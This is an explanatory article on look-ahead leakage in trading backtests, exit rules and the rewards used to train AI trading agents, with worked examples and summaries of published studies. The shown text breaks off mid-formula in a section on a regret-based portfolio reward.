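# Look-ahead leakage in the rewards, exit rules and evaluations of AI agents

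## What an agent knows when it acts, and what its score may use

Look-ahead leakage is an error in training or testing a decision-maker. It occurs when a decision, an exit or a score depends on information that nobody could have had when the decision-maker had to act, and that dependence could not recur in real use. Traders call it look-ahead bias. For example, a trading program tested on last year's prices may show a large profit because a line of its code sells on Tuesday according to Wednesday's price. The profit disappears in live trading, where Wednesday's price is not yet available on Tuesday. People who train and test AI agents make the same error, but it is harder to spot because proper training also uses information from after the agent acted.

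An agent here is a program that observes something, acts, observes what follows and acts again. It may trade shares, repair software or estimate the probability of an election result. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. During training, a developer computes a reward, which is a number based on what happened, and adjusts the policy to increase it. An exit rule decides when a trade, an attempt or a series of attempts ends. The harness is the software that gives the agent its task, runs it and scores it.

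A backtest simulates what a strategy or forecaster would have decided in the past and scores those decisions on what then happened. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) describes a backtest as a claim about a decision that nobody made. The claim is meaningful only if each simulated decision uses no information from after its simulated time.

Decision time is the moment at which the agent must commit to an action, and the information set is everything the agent could have known at that moment. Whether a piece of data belongs in the set depends on when the agent could first have read it, which may be long after the date the data describe. Outsiders see a company's profit for March only when the accounts come out, for example, and the company may restate it later still. Similarly, according to *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, hospitals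 finalise the diagnostic codes for a stay only after the patient has left. A model that takes those codes as inputs and predicts death during the same stay is therefore using information that was not available at decision time, and some of the codes, such as brain death, come close to recording the death itself.

### Two histories that agree so far

There is a simple test for whether an agent has stayed inside its information set. Take two histories that are identical up to time t and differ only afterwards. The agent must do the same thing at t in both. In symbols, write hₜ for everything available by time t in one history, h′ₜ for the same in the other, and π for the policy:

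if hₜ = h′ₜ, then π(hₜ) = π(h′ₜ).

If the policy chooses at random, its action probabilities must match in the two runs. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement the non-anticipativity condition. Fonseca formalizes the comparison of the two runs as a property called temporal non-interference.

An exit rule must pass the same test. Let T be the time at which the rule ends the run. If two histories agree up to time t, and T = t in the first, then T = t must hold in the second too. A rule that meets this condition is a stopping time, which means that at every moment, someone who knows only what has happened so far can tell whether to stop now. Probability theorists call the two-histories condition Galmarino's test. *Me, myself and I* (2020), a control theory paper, uses it in one of its proofs.

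*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which deals with predicting students' results from their activity in online course software, formally states the rule that an input at time t must be a function only of records stamped t or earlier. The paper adds that later records must be removed before any averaging or joining of tables. Suppose an analyst divides each student's clicks by the class average for the whole term and then discards everything after week four. The remaining numbers still depend on later clicks, because the average includes them.

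### Three flips of a coin

A small example shows how much a little foresight is worth. A price starts at 0 and goes up by 1 (U) or down by 1 (D) on each of three fair coin flips. A trader holds one unit from the start and must sell it by the end, so the profit is the price at the sale. The eight possible paths are equally likely.

| Flips | Price after each flip | Sell at the first +1 | Sell just after the first fall | Sell just before the first fall | Sell at the highest point | Final price |
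|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUU | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UUD | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| UDU | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UDD | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| DUU | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DUD | −1, 0, −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| DDU | −1, −2, −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| DDD | −1, −2, −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0 |

(Where the event in the heading never happens, the trader sells after the third flip.)

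Selling at the first +1 and selling just after the first fall are both stopping times, and both earn 0 on average. So does any other exit rule that is a stopping time. This follows from the optional stopping theorem, which the mathematician Joseph Doob proved for martingales. A martingale, such as the coin price, is a process whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value.

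The proof in MIT's lecture notes *Martingales, risk neutral probability, and Black-Scholes option pricing* works one step at a time. Under any honest rule that may run to the third flip, a trader still holding after two flips has decided to hold before seeing the third, which is worth 0 on average whatever came before. So forcing the trader to sell after two flips would not change the average sale price. The same argument removes the second flip and then the first, leaving a sale at the starting price.

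The theorem needs some limit on how long the trader can wait or how far the price can move. A trader with unlimited time and credit could hold until the price reached 100, which eventually happens with probability one, and would then always make 100. This rule uses no future information, but it is impossible to follow because the price may fall further than any lender would tolerate before it reaches 100.

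Selling at the highest point fails the two-histories test. UUU and UUD are identical through the second flip, when the price is 2, but a trader following this rule sells at that point in UUD and holds in UUU. The trader would have to know the third flip to choose between them.

Selling just before the first fall requires seeing only one flip ahead, yet it captures seven eighths of the profit of perfect hindsight. The trader holds through a flip only if it goes up, so holding never loses money. The chance of gaining 1 is 1/2 on the first flip, 1/4 on the second (both must go up) and 1/8 on the third, so the expected profit is 0.875. The equivalent rule without look-ahead is to sell just after the first fall. It sells one step later and earns exactly 1 less in each of the seven paths that contain a fall.

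A rule's average profit cannot show on its own whether the rule looks ahead. In *Martingales and the optional stopping theorem*, Sheffield gives students six exit rules and asks which are stopping times. One of the two that fail is to sell at the last moment when the price is 0. This rule requires knowing the whole remaining path, yet it earns 0 every time. *Information on trajectories* (2026) describes pseudo-stopping times, a wider class of exit times that includes ordinary stopping times, at which every bounded martingale has the same mean as at the start. Conversely, a real price may not behave like a fair coin, and a skilled agent can earn more than 0 on average without seeing anything early. A surprising profit is therefore a reason to run the two-histories test, but it cannot replace the test.

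### Scoring an honest rule by the final price

Now suppose the trader still follows the honest rule "sell at the first +1", but the score changes from the sale price to the sale price minus the final price. This score measures how much better or worse the sale was than holding to the end. In the four paths that begin with U, the trader sells after the first flip, and the scores are −2 for UUU, 0 for UUD, 0 for UDU and +2 for UDD. In the other four paths, the trader sells at the end and the score is 0.

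These scores contain no leak, even though they depend on the final price and nobody could compute them at the moment of sale. The trader did the same thing in all four U paths, as the test requires, and the average score is still 0, so knowing the final price afterwards has created no profit.

A reward may depend on what happens after the action, but the action and the exit may depend only on information available when the agent makes them. All delayed rewards use later information, and a developer who banned it would have almost nothing left to train on. A chess program learns whether a move was good from the result of the game, and a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain can be scored only once it is known whether it rained.

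If an agent sees its reward before its next action, the reward becomes part of the information it acts on. The agent may then use that reward only if the same number would be available by that time in real use. For example, a trading agent that receives a reward today computed from tomorrow's price gets information about that price a day early.

### Where later information gets in

Later information can enter the decision, the exit or selection of results, and the teaching signal.

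Leakage is clearest in the decision itself, when the agent's input includes something from after decision time. Small leaks of this kind add up when an agent decides often. If the trader in the coin example can buy back as well as sell, and one input shows the next flip, the trader holds for every rise and stays out for every fall. It then earns 1.50 on average, more than it would by selling once at the top.

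An exit rule can use future information even if every earlier action used only what was known at the time, as selling at the highest point shows. Choosing among finished results can do the same. If a trader holds to the end in two separate walks and reports only the better result, the reported result averages about 0.94, although each walk averages 0. Picking the best of several attempts is legitimate when the information used to choose it will also be available in use. Here that information is the final outcome, which the trader learns too late to act on.

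The teaching signal is the reward a developer uses to adjust the policy. It is allowed to use information from after the action, but it can still mislead in at least two ways. One is to credit the policy with a sale that nobody could make without knowing later prices. Say the trader chooses after the first flip whether to sell or hold, and the developer credits a hold with the highest price from then on. Over the two remaining flips, that price is on average 0.75 above the current one (2, 1, 0 and 0 in the four cases). Training will push the policy towards holding every time, though holding is worth 0 in use. The policy learns a false value for holding even though it never sees future prices.

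The other way to leak future information is to train a policy repeatedly on one recorded path. Trained this way on UUD, a policy will settle on selling after the second flip. This rule is a valid stopping time and averages 0 on fresh flips, but it earns 2 when scored again on UUD. The leak occurred when the rule was chosen using the full path, so the two-histories test has to cover how the developer arrived at the policy as well as what the policy reads when it runs.

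Kong and colleagues point out that a language model trained on text up to some date, and then tested on decisions from before that date, can draw on more information than a real decision-maker had. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) state the corresponding general rule for prediction, that when a model predicts future outcomes, its test data should not be older than its training data.

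A grader may have seen an outcome that the agent never learns about, so whether that grader can judge the agent's action fairly is a separate question.

### A property of the set-up

An agent can exploit leaked information without intending to cheat, or intending anything at all. The "trader" in the coin example could be a two-line formula. If one column of its input happens to hold the next flip, training will raise the weight on that column because that increases the reward. The fault lies in how someone set up the data, the exit rule and the score, and the same agent would have shown its real ability in a sound harness.

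Kaufman and colleagues gave an early general statement of the problem, without reference to agents, in *Leakage in data mining* (2012). They defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction that the modeller should not legitimately have. For events in time, this becomes a "no time machine" requirement that a prediction use only information available before it is made. They drew on recent cases, including controversies over two public contests, the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge and the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) still opens its survey of definitions with theirs.

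Timing alone does not always determine which information a model can "legitimately" use. What belongs in its information set also depends on what the model is for. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The model would not have that input for a new patient, and the prediction is trivial for a patient who already takes the drugs.

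Careful researchers commonly make this error. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields, and by May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Those totals cover every kind of leakage, including duplicate records and missing test sets, so look-ahead accounts for only part of them. Kapoor and Narayanan do not see these failures as a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan reports several in his own applied work.

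The oldest name for this error, look-ahead bias, comes from finance. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in finance and found that 26.8 per cent acknowledged the bias. The other 73 per cent may be free of it, but readers have little basis for judging whether they are.

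## Backtests that sell at prices the trader could not yet know

Most trading backtests use bars rather than a record of every trade. A bar summarises the trading in one interval, such as a minute or a day, by its first price (the open), highest price, lowest price, last price (the close) and volume traded. It leaves out the path between these prices, including whether the high came before the low.

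A price bar's numbers sit in one row of a table, usually under a single date, but a trader learns them at different times. The open is available as soon as trading starts. The close, the volume, and the final high and low are available only when the interval ends. Code that reads Tuesday's row gets all of them at once, even if the simulated trader is supposed to be acting on Tuesday morning.

A backtest must also assume a fill, which is the execution of an order at a particular price, for each order it simulates, and a reasonable assumption depends on the type of order. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. A limit order to sell at 105 trades only at 105 or higher, so traders use it to take a profit at a target. A stop order to sell at 97 becomes a market order once the market trades at 97 or lower, so traders use it to limit a loss. Traders can place limit and stop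 orders in advance, so a backtest that sells in the middle of a bar is not necessarily looking ahead. For example, a limit order already waiting at 105 can fill without the trader knowing that the price will reach 106.

### Exits that use a later price

The most obvious error is to sell at the bar's high, like the rule of selling at the highest point in the coin example. The code records a sale at 106 because 106 was the highest price of the day. A less obvious version of the same error is a rule that sells 80 per cent of the way from the day's low to its high. The market did reach that price, but nobody could have calculated it before the day ended.

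A backtest can also use the closing price to trigger a sale, then fill the sale at an earlier price. Take the rule "sell if the share closes below its 20-day average", and a day on which the share opens at 100 and closes at 94, with the average at 98. The trader doesn't know the rule has triggered until the close, when the price is 94. If the backtest fills the sale at that day's open, the trader avoids the fall that triggered it and gets 6 more per share than at the close. This mistake is easy to make because the signal and the open have the same date. The usual fix is to fill the sale at the next day's open. Filling at the same day's close is a borderline case, since a trader could estimate the signal a few minutes before the close and send an order in time, but the estimate would sometimes be wrong.

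Trailing stops are harder to get right. A trailing stop follows the price up and never moves down. Suppose a trader buys at the open, at 100, and sets the stop 3 below the highest price since the purchase, so that it starts at 97. The day's high is 106 and its low is 96. A typical loop first raises the stop to 103 because the high was 106, then records a sale at 103, for a gain of 3, because the low was below the stop. That is correct if the price climbed straight to 106 and then fell. If it fell to 96 before rising, the trader would have sold at 97, for a loss of 3. The loop raised the stop using a high that may have come after the low.

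A backtest can fix this by holding the stop fixed during each bar, at the level set by earlier bars, and raising it only after the close. A real trader can follow the same rule by entering a new stop order every evening. On the day in the example, the rule loses 3.

The last of these errors occurs when the price jumps past a stop. Suppose a share closes at 99, the trader has a stop at 97, bad news arrives overnight, and the first trade in the morning is at 92. A backtest that fills the stop at 97 records a sale at a price nobody was offering. The real order would have sold at about 92. To get 97, the trader would have had to sell before the jump, which is like selling just before the first fall in the coin example. The error is largest on the worst days, so it makes a stop look like a guaranteed limit on losses. When a bar opens below the stop, the backtest should fill at the open. A jump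 can also help the trader. If the share opens at 108 and a limit order to sell is waiting at 105, the backtest should fill it at 108. The data doesn't show jumps within a bar, so the backtest should also allow for worse prices on stop orders.

### A bar that may be a gain or a loss

Suppose the trader buys at the open, at 100, with a limit order to sell at a target of 105 and a fixed stop at 97. The day's high is 106, its low is 96 and its close is 101, so the price reached both orders. The trade made 5 if the price reached 105 first, and lost 3 if it reached 97 first. The daily bar doesn't show which came first, because either path could have closed at 101.

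The trader's orders contain no look-ahead, and a trader who was in the market that day would know whether the price reached the stop or the target first. The bar doesn't record which came first, so the program has to assume one. Leakage enters when it assumes the exit that favours the trader. If the code checks the target before the stop, it counts every bar that reaches both as a gain of 5, in effect choosing the better exit after looking at the whole bar.

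The conservative convention is to score an ambiguous trade as a loss of 3. A developer can also run the backtest twice, counting all ambiguous trades as losses in one run and as gains in the other, and report both averages. With these orders, the two results differ by 8 for every ambiguous trade. If one trade in ten is ambiguous, the averages are 0.80 apart, so the order of two lines of code can determine whether a strategy appears to make 0.50 per trade or lose 0.30.

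Probability theory offers a way to check which figure is closer to the truth. If a price starts at 100, moves in small steps and has no tendency to rise or fall, the chance that it reaches 105 before 97 is 3/8. The average profit is 5 × 3/8 − 3 × 5/8 = 0, as the optional stopping theorem requires. A convention that counts some of the losses as gains will report an average profit on such a price, even though the true average is zero. The proportion of winning trades is not a reliable guide to profit either. With a target 1 above the purchase price and a stop 9 below it, nine in ten trades on the same price will win, but the average profit will still be zero.

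Finer data resolves most of these cases, since a minute bar seldom contains both the target and the stop. Orders that are closer together require finer data. A programmer could instead guess the path, for example by assuming that the price went first to whichever extreme is nearer the open. Here the low is nearer, so the guess gives a loss, but the bar doesn't show whether the price took that path.

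The conservative convention penalises tight exits more than wide ones because tight exits produce more ambiguous bars, so a search for the best stop distance on coarse data will favour wide stops. The convention is also conservative only for the strategy that the developer hopes to recommend, because applying it to the baseline makes the recommended strategy look better.

Backtests need the same care when the trader buys in the middle of a bar. If the trader above had bought through a limit order at 98, the price must have fallen to 96 after the purchase, since it had to pass 98 on its way down from 100. But it might have risen to 106 before the purchase.

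### What an honest stop can earn

The coin example had no reward for holding, but shares have on average earned more than cash. A portfolio's risk premium, π, is its expected return μ minus the risk-free rate r_f. In *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, Kaminski and Lo (2014) worked out how a stop-loss rule changes the average return when π is positive.

Their rule holds a portfolio until its total return over the last J periods drops below −γ, and then moves everything into a risk-free asset. It moves back after a single period in which the portfolio, which the investor no longer holds, returns at least δ. The position in period t depends only on returns up to period t − 1, so the rule passes the two-histories test. Write sₜ = 1 when the investor holds the portfolio and sₜ = 0 when the investor is out of it, and let p₀ be the probability of being out. Returns with and without the rule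 differ only in the periods spent out, so the rule changes the expected return by

Δμ = p₀ (r_f − E[rₜ | sₜ = 0]).

Kaminski and Lo call this the stopping premium. Now suppose that the portfolio follows a random walk, meaning that each period's return is an independent draw from one distribution with mean μ. Whether the investor is out depends on past returns, and past returns contain no information about the next one. The expected return of the portfolio during the periods out is therefore still μ, and the formula becomes

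Δμ = p₀ (r_f − μ) = −p₀π.

If the risk premium is 6 per cent a year and the investor is out of the market a fifth of the time, the stop costs 1.2 percentage points a year. The cost comes from missing the premium while in cash. Selling after a fall does no harm in itself here, because the fall makes the investment neither a better nor a worse bet. If the premium were zero, the stop would make no difference to returns, as with the coin.

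In a random walk, a stop does not improve the Sharpe ratio either, even though it reduces volatility. This ratio, which people who sell trading strategies usually quote, is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. An annual value above 2 is rare for a real strategy. Kaminski and Lo's formulas imply that the ratio with the stop is at most √(1 − p₀) times the ratio without it. In the example just given, with a volatility of 16 per cent, the ratio falls from 0.375 to about 0.33.

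The derivation assumes only that the rule sets each position using information from the previous period or earlier. It therefore also covers profit targets, trailing stops and time limits, as long as the alternative to holding is cash. If adding an exit rule greatly raises a strategy's average return, either past returns helped predict later ones in that market or the exit used prices from after the decision.

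Kaminski and Lo also show how predictable returns must be for a stop to help when it uses only prices known at the time. Suppose returns have momentum, so that each one tends to repeat a fraction ρ of the previous one's deviation from the mean. For reasonable settings of the rule, a stop then adds to the expected return if ρ is at least π/σ, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio over the same interval. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 corresponds to 0.29 a month, so ρ between successive months would have to be at least 0.29, which is high. If returns tend to reverse instead, the stop lowers the expected return because the investor misses the rebound.

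A stop can also help when the market switches between a good state, with expected return μ₁, and a bad state, with expected return μ₂. For the stop to help, the bad state must return less than cash, and the market must be in that state for at least (μ₁ − r_f)/(μ₁ − μ₂) of the time the trader is out of the market. If the expected returns are 12 and −12 per cent and the risk-free rate r_f is 3 per cent, that share is three eighths.

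On real data the gains were modest. Kaminski and Lo applied stops to S&P 500 futures from January 1993 to November 2011, with Treasury-note futures as the safer asset. Stops that reacted over short periods mostly reduced returns, while some that worked over a month or longer increased them. In one setting, the annual return rose by 1.5 percentage points, volatility fell by 5 percentage points and the Sharpe ratio rose by as much as 20 per cent. Part of that gain came from the bonds, which had momentum after long falls in shares. A 20 per cent improvement raises a Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to only 0.6, so an exit rule that raises it from 0.5 to 3 needs a different explanation. A developer can look for one by running the same rule on randomly generated prices.

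### Changing one rule at a time

The effect of a leak in a published strategy is hard to measure, because correcting the leak usually changes several other things too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Alpha Disappears* by building one clean backtest and then breaking one rule at a time.

In the clean version, the model uses only information available by the close of day t. It scores every share, and the simulated trader buys the top-scoring tenth in equal amounts at the open of day t + 1. The model learns to predict returns from one open to a later open, so its training returns start at the trader's purchase price. Trading costs 0.05 per cent of the amount traded.

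Zhang and colleagues ran this on daily bars from 2010 to 2024 for 439 shares from the US S&P 500 index and 186 from China's CSI 300. They tested six kinds of model on each year from 2016 to 2024, using only earlier data for training, and predicted returns over either 5 or 20 trading days. The simplest model, momentum, needs no training and ranks shares by their return over the last 20 days. Ridge regression is a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, and LightGBM combines many decision trees. The other three are neural networks. Two of them, an LSTM and a Transformer, use a sequence of past days, and the third uses data on related shares.

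Each of the five violations changes one thing:

- The same-day-open fill buys at the open of day t, although the inputs include that day's high, low, close and volume.
- Centred averages replace averages over past days with averages over a window that reaches three days into the future.
- Global normalisation rescales the inputs with means and standard deviations from the whole data set, where the clean version uses only the training years.
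- The future-informed graph decides which shares are related from their correlations over about six months on either side of the start of the month.
- The same-day-close fill buys at the close of day t, the last price that the inputs contain.

The table gives the clean Sharpe ratio for US shares at the 5-day horizon and how much each violation adds to it. The ratios are annual, and Zhang and colleagues do not subtract the risk-free rate.

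| | Momentum | Ridge | LightGBM | Graph network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Sharpe ratio | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Same-day-open fill | +5.41 | +21.65 | +22.83 | +21.06 | +4.26 | +6.09 |
| Centred averages | 0.00 | +19.43 | +20.11 | +18.83 | +4.67 | +9.19 |
| Global normalisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.38 |
| Future-informed graph | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.26 |
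| Same-day-close fill | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.41 |

The first two violations give ordinary models impossibly high ratios. The same-day-open fill raises ridge regression's ratio from 0.68 to 22.33. If daily returns were normally distributed, a model with a ratio of 0.68 would lose money on about 48 days in 100, and one with a ratio of 22.33 on about 8. The pattern is the same for the Chinese shares, where ridge regression starts at 0.84 and gains 26.16 from the open fill and 21.70 from centred averages.

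The size of the gain depends on how much of the return being scored is already in the inputs. With the same-day-open fill, the trader earns the return from Tuesday's open to Wednesday's open. The inputs include Tuesday's close, so the only part of that return they lack is the overnight move. Momentum gains less because Tuesday is only one of the 20 days in its ranking, but its Sharpe ratio still rises by more than 5 points. Centred averages include prices from the days over which the model will hold the shares, and any model that learns from data will pick up on this in training. Momentum does not use those averages, so its result does not change.

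When the trade fills at the same day's close, the return starts at the price where the inputs end, so the two do not overlap. The trader acts impossibly fast, but gains from this only if the signal also predicts the move from the close to the next open. Global normalisation uses future data, but it rescales a given input in the same way for every share, so it hardly affects which shares rank highest on a given day. The future-informed graph contains information about which shares will move together, but this is of little use without knowing whether they will rise or fall.

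The close fill adds "almost nothing" only in comparison with gains of 20. The Transformer gains 0.41 from it, which would turn a losing strategy into one with a slightly positive ratio. Across both markets and both horizons, the effect ranges from −0.31 to +0.48 with no clear pattern, so most of it is probably noise. A developer who tried several fill conventions and kept the best could still gain half a point.

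Two checks that usually reassure people about a backtest, raising trading costs and looking for steady results from year to year, did not expose the large leaks. With costs at 0.5 per cent of the amount traded, ten times the standard assumption, the Sharpe ratio of the clean ridge strategy on US shares fell to −2.43, but it was still 14.73 with the open fill and 14.67 with centred averages. A real advantage tends to vary with market conditions, while knowing tomorrow's price is equally useful every year. Both leaks raised the ridge result in all nine test years, in both markets and at both horizons.

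Changing the data exposed the leaks. When Zhang and colleagues altered only prices from after the decision in the 2024 test, the scores of the model with centred averages changed, while the clean model's stayed the same. When they replaced the day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open, the leaky version's Sharpe ratio with trades filled at the opening price fell by 35.35 for US shares and 20.43 for Chinese shares, while the clean version's changed only slightly.

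The study varies model inputs and the timing of purchases but does not test stop or target exits, since its trader sells a share only when it drops out of the top tenth. The figure of 21.65 therefore measures the effect of deciding from the close and filling at the open, not the damage done by a faulty trailing stop. The clean results may somewhat overstate performance, because the study does not fully reconstruct which companies belonged to each index on each past date. That matters less for the gains, since both sides of each comparison use the same companies.

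Centred averages have also appeared in a leading finance journal. A study there claimed to find short periods in which stock-market returns were predictable. It estimated its forecasting model with a two-sided kernel, which weights observations from both before and after each date. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) re-examined the study in *Pockets of Predictability* and found that most of its conclusions no longer held when they used only observations from before each date.

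### When the signal and the fill share a price

Filling orders at the same day's close proved harmless for large companies whose shares trade constantly and for signals built on daily bars, but that result does not carry over to every market. *Better Opt Out* (Honarvar and Howard, 2025) examines signals that use option prices to predict share returns. Its data had option and share prices from different times, which was enough to create look-ahead bias.

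Corporate bonds are a more extreme case, because they trade rarely and the recorded price may be some way from what the bond is worth. Suppose a bond is worth 100 but last traded at 99.50, because a hurried seller accepted a dealer's low bid. A strategy that buys bonds after their prices fall will pick this one. If the backtest also buys at 99.50 and the next recorded price is 100, it counts the pricing error that triggered the purchase as a profit of about 0.5 per cent, even though the bond's value never changed.

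Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti (2026), in *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis*, removed this effect by leaving a gap between the price used for the signal and the price at which the return starts. One of their methods takes the signal from at least one business day earlier, and another starts the return at the beginning of the next month. The reported effect of short-term reversal, the tendency of bonds to recover after a recent fall, shrank from 0.99 per cent a month to 0.09. Dickerson and colleagues class this as a problem of measurement and execution, separate from look-ahead bias, because a trader could have seen the old price but could not have traded at it. A backtest that fills orders at the close has both this problem and look-ahead bias.

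### Filters that remove trades after the fact

Researchers routinely filter financial data to remove errors and contracts that hardly trade. A filter can leak in the same way as an exit rule if it keeps or removes trades based on what happened after the purchase.

In *Too Good to Be True*, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Duarte, Jones and colleagues tried to replicate three influential papers on trading options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. One of the three reported average returns of more than 3 per cent a day, according to Rice Business' *When Research Promises the Impossible, Investors Pay the Price*. That paper's strategy traded call options, which are rights to buy, and filtered out those that were not liquid enough. The filters used each contract's average price over the whole day, but the strategy was supposed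 to choose its contracts at the start of that day. With only the information available at the start, the returns were far smaller and the risk was higher.

Monthly figures are available for two of the strategies. LeCompte, in *Look-ahead Bias in Option Trading Backtests*, gives them from an October 2023 draft of the paper, as averages before trading costs:

| Strategy | Period | As published, per month | Corrected, per month |
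|---|---|---|---|
| Options chosen by the company's profitability | January 2012 to June 2020 | 2.27% | 0.10% |
| Calls, earning a return for providing liquidity | January 1996 to April 2016 | 1.52% | 0.19% |

The correction removed about 96 per cent of the first return and 88 per cent of the second. Neither is comparable with the 3 per cent, which is a daily return. In the same research, Dickerson and colleagues report that filters applied after the fact had inflated the reported Sharpe ratios, which measure risk-adjusted performance, by an order of magnitude.

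A made-up example shows how a sensible filter can do this. A trader buys four options at 1.00 dollar each, and a month later they are worth 2.50, 1.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The average is 0.9875, a loss of just over 1 per cent. Suppose the researcher, considering prices that low unreliable, drops every option priced below 0.125 dollars at the end of the month as well as at the start. This removes the two options that collapsed, so the remaining two average 1.90 and the strategy shows a gain of 90 per cent. The filter has excluded the worst trades using prices the trader could not have known when buying.

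The same filter is legitimate at the time of purchase, because a trader can see an option's price before deciding whether to buy. Garcia-Ares and Muravyev (2025), in *Option returns*, follow the correction that Duarte and colleagues proposed. They require a price of at least 0.125 dollars, a positive bid and some outstanding contracts, but they check these conditions only when they open a position and keep the option's return in the results whatever happens to it afterwards.

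Some of the predictability in option returns survives the correction by Duarte and colleagues. Garcia-Ares and Muravyev report that the average known pattern still earned 0.5 per cent a month beyond what standard risks explain, with a Sharpe ratio of around 0.5. In their own data, more than half of the average effect arose on two days of the month, the Friday when monthly options expire and the following Monday. Many investors sell new options on those days to replace the expiring ones, which pushes prices down. A trader could plausibly earn a modest return from this price pressure without knowing future prices.

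Filters on returns can also distort backtests. Researchers often cap extreme returns so that a few outliers do not dominate an average. Dickerson and colleagues found bond studies that calculated the cap from the full sample and applied it to returns earned after the portfolio had been chosen. The cap accounted for the entire premium of 0.30 per cent a month in a strategy that bought bonds with strong returns over the previous six months and bet against those with weak ones. A twelve-month version lost 0.13 per cent a month without the cap and appeared to make money with it. They recommend setting the cap only from data that existed when the portfolio was formed.

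Cleaning prices with later data is sometimes justified. Dickerson and colleagues themselves use a filter to find prices that jump and then quickly return to their old level, which requires seeing the later prices. If the jump was a typing error, nobody could have traded at that price, and removing it makes the simulation more realistic. But a real crash followed by a quick recovery can look the same. The researchers therefore publish charts of every bond that a filter affects, so that others can inspect each correction.

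Papers often describe their methods in too little detail for that kind of inspection. To reproduce the results of one options study, Duarte and colleagues had to try 190 procedures before they could work out how the sample had been selected, Rice Business reports. Duarte argues that look-ahead bias would be much easier to detect if papers were easier to replicate, and suspects that it affects more options papers than the three the team examined.

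## Trading agents trained on a reward made from later prices

A trading agent must not act on later prices in a backtest, but training it usually requires them to calculate rewards. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes actions that earn higher rewards more likely. Using later prices is harmless if they only affect the reward. They leak if they also reach the agent's inputs, or if some of them come from the test period.

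### Grading a decision by its result

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a small language model to read about one security on one day and give it one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. The inputs include prices, news, company accounts and economic statistics. An early version, Trading-R0, used a reward based on excess return. If Pₜ is the share price at the decision and Pₜ₊ₕ the price H steps later, the share's return is r = log Pₜ₊ₕ − log Pₜ. The excess return e is r minus the market's return over the same period. If a share gains 4 per cent while the market gains 1 per cent, e is about 3 per cent and a buy rating was right. A rating in the right direction earns

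R = b × (1 − | |s| − I(e) | / 2) × m(e) − κ.

Here b is the maximum reward and |s| is the strength of the rating (1 for buy or sell, 2 for strong buy or strong sell). I(e) is the rating strength that the move justified, m(e) grows with the size of the move up to a limit of 1, and κ is a trading cost. A rating in the wrong direction earns a penalty, and a hold earns a positive reward only if e is close to zero.

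Trading-R0 trained unstably, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to mixing this reward with another for the format of the answer. The final model, Trading-R1, learns in stages, and its decision reward compares the model's rating with a label for that day. An exact match scores 1, the right direction with the wrong strength scores 0.75, and the worst mismatch scores −2.25. Xiao and colleagues describe the labels as combining returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, each divided by its recent volatility. Their printed algorithm, however, compares each price with the price 3, 7 or 15 days earlier. If the code does the same, the labels measure past returns, which the model can largely work out from its inputs, and training rewards it for recognising a recent rise instead of predicting a future one.

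If the labels do look forward, it is sound to reward a decision by its later result, because the agent cannot tell apart days with identical inputs. Suppose the agent sees the same inputs on 100 days, and the share then beats the market by 2 per cent on 60 days and trails it by 2 per cent on the other 40. Buying beats the market by 0.4 per cent on average. Buying only on the 60 good days would earn more, but nothing in the inputs distinguishes those days, so training can only push the agent towards the action with the best average result.

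The same argument works in symbols. Write h for the information set and a for the action. A standard training step multiplies the reward by the gradient of log π(a | h), the direction that makes the action more likely, and on average

E[R ∇log π(a | h)] = E[ E[R | h, a] ∇log π(a | h) ].

The expected step depends only on the average reward given h and a. Everything else in the later price is noise, which averages out over enough independent days.

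Trading-R1 has few independent days to learn from, though. Its roughly 100,000 training examples come from 14 securities on about 354 trading days, with 20 versions of the inputs for each. That makes about 5,000 distinct outcomes, and 15-day returns that start on neighbouring days share most of their prices. A model trained on each outcome 20 times may learn to recognise the day, in which case the reward teaches it what happened rather than what was likely.

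### Regret against the best allocation

The portfolio agent that Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) describe in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* has a reward containing much more of the future. The agent divides money among shares, government bonds and a mix of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds. Its reward is its regret with a minus sign, where regret is how much less it earned than an allocation chosen in hindsight:

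rewardₜ = −μ̄ · (w* − wₜ).

Here wₜ is the agent's allocation and μ̄ holds each asset's average return over the next n = 14 business days. The hindsight allocation w* is the w that maximises

(w · μ̄ − R_f) / √(w · Σw) − c‖w − wₜ₋₁‖₁.

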